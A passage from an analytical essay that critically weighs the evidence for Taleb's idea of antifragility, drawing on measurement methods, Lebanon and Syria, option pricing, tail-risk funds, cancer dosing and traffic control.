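A third approach is to look for the potential to improve. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodríguez, 2026) used banking-risk questions to compare five arrangements of AI language models, from a single model to teams that debate or divide up the work. The researchers added contradictions, ambiguities, outdated information and excess detail to the questions, and an automatic judge marked the answers. Average quality fell by 32% to 35%, but all five arrangements had "antifragility-compatible" scores, and the one whose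 quality fell most had the highest score.

This happened because the score doesn't measure quality. De la Chica and colleagues use the judge's marks to estimate how much stress each arrangement experienced, then check whether that stress varied more than the stress they applied. They think the extra variation could give a future system something to learn from, but they report that none of the five arrangements improved under stress. They would also label an arrangement fragile if it evened out the stress, though most engineers would probably call it robust.

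### Comparing the verdicts

| Measure | What it compares | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Taleb and Douady's heuristic | Average result of equal steps up and down with the result in the middle | The average is better |
| Pineda and colleagues | Satisfaction with and without disturbance | Satisfaction rises |
| Alatorre and colleagues | Price changes, weighted by market turbulence | The weighted average is positive |
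| *RESMETRIC* | Resilience at successive dips | Resilience rises |
| Jin | Regret at different levels of volatility | Regret grows less than proportionally |
| de la Chica and colleagues | Variation in estimated stress with variation in the stress put in | Estimated stress varies more |

Only the heuristic directly tests for antifragility in Taleb's sense, and results from different rows aren't comparable. A gene network, a stock and a gas detector could all count as "antifragile" without having anything in common. Even within one row, systems can be meaningfully ranked only if the outcome, the range of shocks and the method of calculation stay the same.

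A direct test of antifragility in Taleb's sense is easy to describe. Researchers could choose the outcome to measure and the length of the trial in advance, then randomly assign athletes to train either 10 hours every week or 8 and 12 hours in alternate weeks. If the steady group clearly did better, the claim that athletes gain from swings of two hours would be false. One group has to actually alternate because a hard week may leave an athlete tired for the next one, and a curve based on people who always train for 8, 10 or 12 hours would miss that.

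## Weighing the examples and the evidence

Taleb's book contains few tests of that kind. He mostly argues from history, and a writer who already knows how events turned out can easily pick the cases that fit the argument.

In *Creative Resilience*, the *Nature* review that prompted Taleb's letter, Shermer (2012) raises this problem with Taleb's claim that size hurts "at times of stress". Taleb cites the poor record of corporate mergers and the extinction of the mammoths. Shermer warns of hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were) and confirmation bias (noticing evidence that fits a belief and overlooking the rest). He replies that many large mammals are holding their own and that Apple and Google are flourishing.

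Shermer's examples refute only the claim that size is always harmful, which Taleb doesn't make. Shermer also picked them knowing how they had turned out, so they have the same weakness as the mammoth example.

Taleb's evidence on mergers is better than a list of famous failures. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he cites the economist Richard Roll, who found mergers irrational given their past results, and says that more recent data still show no gain from them. But a merger can disappoint because the buyer paid too much or the two companies didn't fit. Average merger results also don't show that large companies do especially badly under stress.

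To test that, researchers would have to choose the companies before a recession, include small ones, and count the failures in both groups. They would also need figures from a calm year for comparison. Suppose they follow 100 large companies and 1,000 small ones:

| | Large companies that fail | Small companies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Calm year | 1 of 100 (1%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| Recession | 4 of 100 (4%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

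Newspapers would cover the four large failures and ignore most of the small ones, though small companies fail more often in both years. Whether size hurts under stress depends on how the change in failure rates is measured. The recession quadruples the failure rate of large companies and only doubles that of small ones, which favours Taleb. But it raises the rate by three percentage points for large companies and eight for small ones, which favours Shermer. Anyone who claims that size hurts under stress has to say in advance which measure counts.

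### Lebanon and Syria

One of Taleb's historical comparisons looks more like a controlled experiment. In another passage that Alexander quotes, he writes that Lebanon and Syria had similar wealth per person a century ago and shared a culture, languages and even jokes. The only difference, he says, was that the Baath Party set out to modernise Syria while Lebanon had a "totally benign" state. By the time of the book, Lebanon was between three and six times as rich, despite its own long civil war.

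Syria's war began in 2011, the year before the book came out. It killed an estimated 306,887 civilians in its first ten years, according to UN News (2022), or about 1.5% of the population. The World Bank's *Syria's Post-Conflict Reconstruction Costs Estimated at $216 billion* (2025) reports that real GDP fell by nearly 53% between 2010 and 2022. The reconstruction cost in its title is almost ten times Syria's projected GDP for 2024. A separate World Bank assessment (2025) found that income per person was $830 that year and that one Syrian in four lived in extreme poverty. The economy has begun to recover since the Assad government fell in December 2024, and the World Bank's country report *Syrian Arab Republic* (April 2026) estimates that it grew by 2% to 4% in 2025.

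Lebanon's economy also collapsed, starting in 2019. The World Bank's *Lebanon Sinking into One of the Most Severe Global Crises Episodes* (2021) ranks the crisis among the ten worst anywhere since the mid-nineteenth century, and possibly among the worst three. By 2024, real GDP had fallen by nearly 40%, according to the World Bank's *Fragile Stabilization Fuels Growth in Lebanon* (2025). The currency lost 98% of its value and the crisis pushed more than a third of the population into poverty, according to the World Bank's *Lebanon* country page. War with Israel in 2023–24 added to the damage. The economy then grew by an estimated 4.2% in 2025, but fighting resumed in March 2026, and the World Bank forecast a 6.4% contraction for that year, according to The National's *World Bank projects Lebanon's GDP to contract by 6.4 per cent* (2026).

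Even so, Lebanon probably remained several times richer per person. Its GDP was about $21.8 billion in 2021, according to Public Finance Focus' *World Bank scathing about Lebanon's 'deliberate depression' caused by ruling class*, and Syria's was $21.4 billion in 2024. Lebanon has roughly a quarter of Syria's population, so its output per person was about four times as high. Taleb's ratio therefore still held, but only because both economies had shrunk so much.

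### Judging fragile states in advance

Taleb deserves some credit for foresight. In *The Black Swan* (2007), he wrote that apparently calm dictatorships such as Syria and Saudi Arabia were at greater risk of chaos than Italy, with its constant political turmoil. Syria was at war four years later, although the Saudi monarchy survived the Arab Spring.

In *The Calm Before the Storm* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2015), Taleb and Treverton developed this idea into five signs of a fragile country: centralised government, an economy that depends on too few industries, heavy debt, too little political change, and no record of surviving large shocks. They judged Lebanon robust, arguing that its civil war had decentralised the state and balanced power between religious groups, and that countries that survive chaos tend to be "vaccinated" against more of it.

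Whether the article was right about Lebanon depends on the outcome considered. Lebanon did well at avoiding civil war, since it took in huge numbers of Syrian refugees without one breaking out. But the article also credits the country's living standards to its small size and lack of central control, and on living standards the judgment was badly wrong within five years.

Taleb and Treverton's own list of sources of fragility could have warned them about Lebanon. They call debt perhaps the most critical source, yet they say nothing about Lebanon's debt. In a later essay on the collapse, *A Lebanese Technology Transfer*, Taleb describes the central bank as the operator of a Ponzi scheme that paid high interest on dollar deposits for as long as new money came in. People closed their businesses to live on deposits that paid 7%.

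In the essay, Taleb blames the collapse on this scheme and on the bank's efforts to hold the currency steady, since "nothing fragilizes more than artificial stability". He adds that he warned of the danger in a 1998 talk in Beirut sponsored by the central bank. This explanation is plausible and fits his general theory. But if disorder explains Lebanon's success and artificial stability explains its failure, the theory could have accounted for either result. It could have been proved wrong only if Taleb had said in 2012 or 2015 which of the two mattered more.

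The World Bank's explanation of Lebanon's crisis is less favourable to Taleb. It blames the country's leaders, who failed to agree on a response but agreed to defend a bankrupt system that had enriched a few. Dividing power among many groups may make it harder for any one of them to seize control, as Taleb and Treverton say, but it may also make it harder for the state to act in an emergency.

Their other judgments are hard to score because they give no dates or probabilities. They called Venezuela fragile, and its economy collapsed over the following years. They called Saudi Arabia "an easy call" for fragility, but the monarchy then survived a drop of more than $70 in the oil price, though it could still prove fragile later. They also described the former Soviet states as relatively stable, although Ukraine was already fighting a war in its east.

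Lebanon survived chaos and its economy still collapsed later, so surviving chaos doesn't reliably protect a country from economic collapse, and one such case is enough to disprove a universal rule. Comparing Lebanon with Syria can't show why one did better than the other, because they also differed in size, religious make-up, banking and foreign involvement, and any of these could account for some of the gap.

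The economists Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer used more than 200 years of data from around the world and found that long periods of low market volatility tend to precede banking crises, according to a summary by getAbstract. This supports Taleb's suspicion of calm much better than a single pair of neighbours does, although the study covers banks and markets, not civil wars or souks.

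### Paying for antifragility

Even if something clearly gains from disorder, it may cost more than it is worth. The oil option's price stayed at $1 however widely oil prices swung, but a seller who expected oil to end at $5 or $15 would charge $2.50, the average of payouts of $0 and $5. The buyer would then lose $2.50 half the time and make $2.50 the other half, for an average profit of zero.

At that price the option is still antifragile. If oil ends at $1 or $19 instead, the average profit is $2, and if it ends at $8 or $12, the average loss is $1.50. But the buyer now makes money on average only if prices swing more widely than the seller expected.

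Falkenstein argues on Falkenblog that option buyers have usually overpaid. The VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the S&P 500, has historically been about 1% higher than the volatility that followed. The gap has been larger for options that pay only after extreme moves. He also points to the VXX, an investment product that tracks VIX futures, which tends to rise when shares fall but has a "horrible long-run return".

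The VXX is weaker evidence than the VIX, because some of its losses come from repeatedly replacing expiring futures. The VIX gap is a problem for the claim that options are generally cheap, but it doesn't prove that buyers are foolish, since people also pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

Alexander sees the same problem outside finance. Taleb compares a banker with a steady salary to a brother who drives a cab for the same average income, and prefers the cab because a banker can lose everything at once. Alexander replies that banks already pay more to compensate for this risk. Giving the brothers equal incomes, like fixing the option's price at $1, assumes that the safer position costs nothing extra.

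He concludes that Taleb's advice makes sense only if people systematically underprice antifragility, and he isn't sure the book addresses this. He guesses Taleb would answer that people underestimate Black Swans. Professional option traders might price volatility properly because that is their job, while everyone else underestimates it. This is possible, but Falkenstein's figures suggest the opposite of underpricing in the one area where prices are easy to check.

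### Universa and AQR

Taleb advises Universa, an investment fund that protects clients against market crashes. Universa returned 3,612% in March 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic hit share prices, according to Validea's *Black Swan Debate Fueled by AQR and a 3,612% Return*. AQR, a large investment firm, warned that the strategies that gain the most in a crash probably lose most or all of their money in good times, perhaps many times over. Taleb accused AQR of publishing flawed research, and his argument with its co-founder Cliff Asness soon turned into personal insults, according to Financial Advisor's *Black Swan Author Spars With Quant Legend Over Tail Risk Hedges*.

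The insults accompanied a serious disagreement about what to measure. Advisor Perspectives' *Empirical Support for Tail Risk Strategies* (2020) argues, in support of Taleb, that these funds are a form of insurance and investors should judge them by their effect on a whole portfolio. Universa likewise says that a small amount of crash protection lets clients take more risk with the rest of their money.

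The argument is mathematically sound. Suppose shares gain 15% a year for four years and then lose 40%. An investor who starts with $100 ends with about $105. Now suppose protection costs 3% of the portfolio in each good year and reduces the crash loss by 10 percentage points. The investor gains 12% a year for four years, loses 30% in the fifth, and ends with about $110. The protection cost 12 points and paid back only 10, but the investor is still better off because avoiding a large loss leaves more money to grow.

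This works only if the protection pays enough in a crash to justify its price. If it added just 6 points in the crash, the investor would end with about $104, less than with no protection. A simpler approach, keeping a quarter of the money in cash that earns nothing, would hold the crash loss to the same 30% and leave about $107. Crash protection should therefore be compared with other ways of reducing risk, as well as with no protection.

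The available return data are inconclusive. Dubach reports in *Long Volatility Premium* that a portfolio with 3.3% in Universa and the rest in the S&P 500 grew by 12.3% a year over ten years, beating the index, but this is a blogger's summary rather than an independent audit. The 3,612% figure for March 2020 must use a base other than the full 3.3% allocation, because a gain of that size on the full allocation would have more than doubled the whole portfolio in a month. The base was probably a much smaller sum, such as the amount spent on options.

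The student investment club BSIC cites a less favorable analysis, in which short-term US Treasury bonds had a similar return and worst loss from 2007 to 2020 to a portfolio with 90% in shares and 10% in crash protection. The analysis used a publicly traded fund as a stand-in for the protection, and BSIC thinks Universa's own methods do better than the simple options in AQR's research. Outsiders can't check how much better without details of those methods.

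Funds that bet on volatility gained during the market turmoil of April 2025, according to YieldReport's *Foresight Alternative Investment Review* (2025). But these funds are designed to gain in a crisis. AQR's objection is about how much they cost in the years between crises, and one good month isn't evidence about that.

### Evidence from cancer and traffic

The strongest evidence for antifragility comes from studies of how a system responds to different amounts of the same input. Axenie, López-Corona and colleagues (2023) describe several such studies in medicine and engineering in *Antifragility as a complex system's response to perturbations, volatility, and time*, the preprint of the review *Antifragility in complex dynamical systems*.

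In cancer treatment, the best schedule can depend on how the share of cells killed changes with the dose. Suppose a dose of 5 units kills 20% of a tumour's cells, a dose of 10 kills 60%, and no cells regrow between doses. Two days at 5 units leave 64% of the cells, while one day at 10 and one at zero leave only 40%, with the same total dose. If 5 units killed 40% instead, two days at that dose would leave 36%, and the steady schedule would be better. These figures are invented, but they show why researchers need to measure the dose-response curve before choosing a schedule.

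Much of the work on such schedules uses mathematical models. These can show which schedule should work if their assumptions about tumour growth and drug resistance are correct, but not whether patients live longer.

Adaptive therapy for cancer brings the idea closer to clinical use. Continuous treatment kills the cells that respond to a drug and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. In adaptive therapy, doctors pause and restart treatment depending on how the tumour responds, which produces long periods of high dose followed by long periods of none. Axenie and colleagues report "some success" with this general approach but give no survival figures.

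Even a clear benefit to patients wouldn't prove that the variation was responsible. Treatment breaks can also reduce the total dose, and doctors time them to suit each tumour. To isolate the effect of variation, a trial would have to compare steady and uneven schedules with the same total dose. A comparison with ordinary care matters more to patients, but it tests the whole treatment and not just convexity.

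Traffic is a clear example of fragility. Axenie and colleagues reproduce measurements from a major junction in central London, where delays grew faster and faster as more cars arrived. Alternating between light and heavy traffic therefore causes longer delays on average than steady medium traffic. Weighting the average by the number of cars widens the gap, since more drivers experience the long delays than the short ones.

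Engineers have tried to make traffic systems antifragile by controlling them better. In *Antifragile perimeter control*, Sun, Makridis and colleagues (2024) trained a program to limit how many cars enter a crowded part of a city. According to a review by Axenie and colleagues, the program learned a cautious strategy and, in simulations, handled disruptions better than fixed traffic lights and several more advanced controllers.

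But a controller can do better than others without gaining from disruption. If a disruption adds 5 minutes to each journey under the new controller and 10 under the old one, the new controller is more robust, but drivers would still prefer no disruption. To show antifragility in Taleb's sense, the researchers would have to find that traffic flowed better on average with uneven disruptions than with even ones. Axenie and colleagues themselves warn that the verdict on a system can depend on how performance is measured.

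Evidence about people and organisations is even thinner. *Antifragility and Growth Through Adversity* (2026), a review of research on mental health, performance and quality of life, reports that empirical studies are still scarce and calls for better measurements and studies that follow people over time.

Shermer complained in 2012 that Taleb offered no checklist for companies or countries. The risk consultant David Hillson (2023) wrote in *Beyond resilience* that there had been little progress in finding practical ways for organisations to use the idea. This is one practitioner's opinion, but he thinks antifragility could be a powerful addition to resilience. He derives his four proposed types of organisational antifragility from metaphors rather than from organisations that have tried them.
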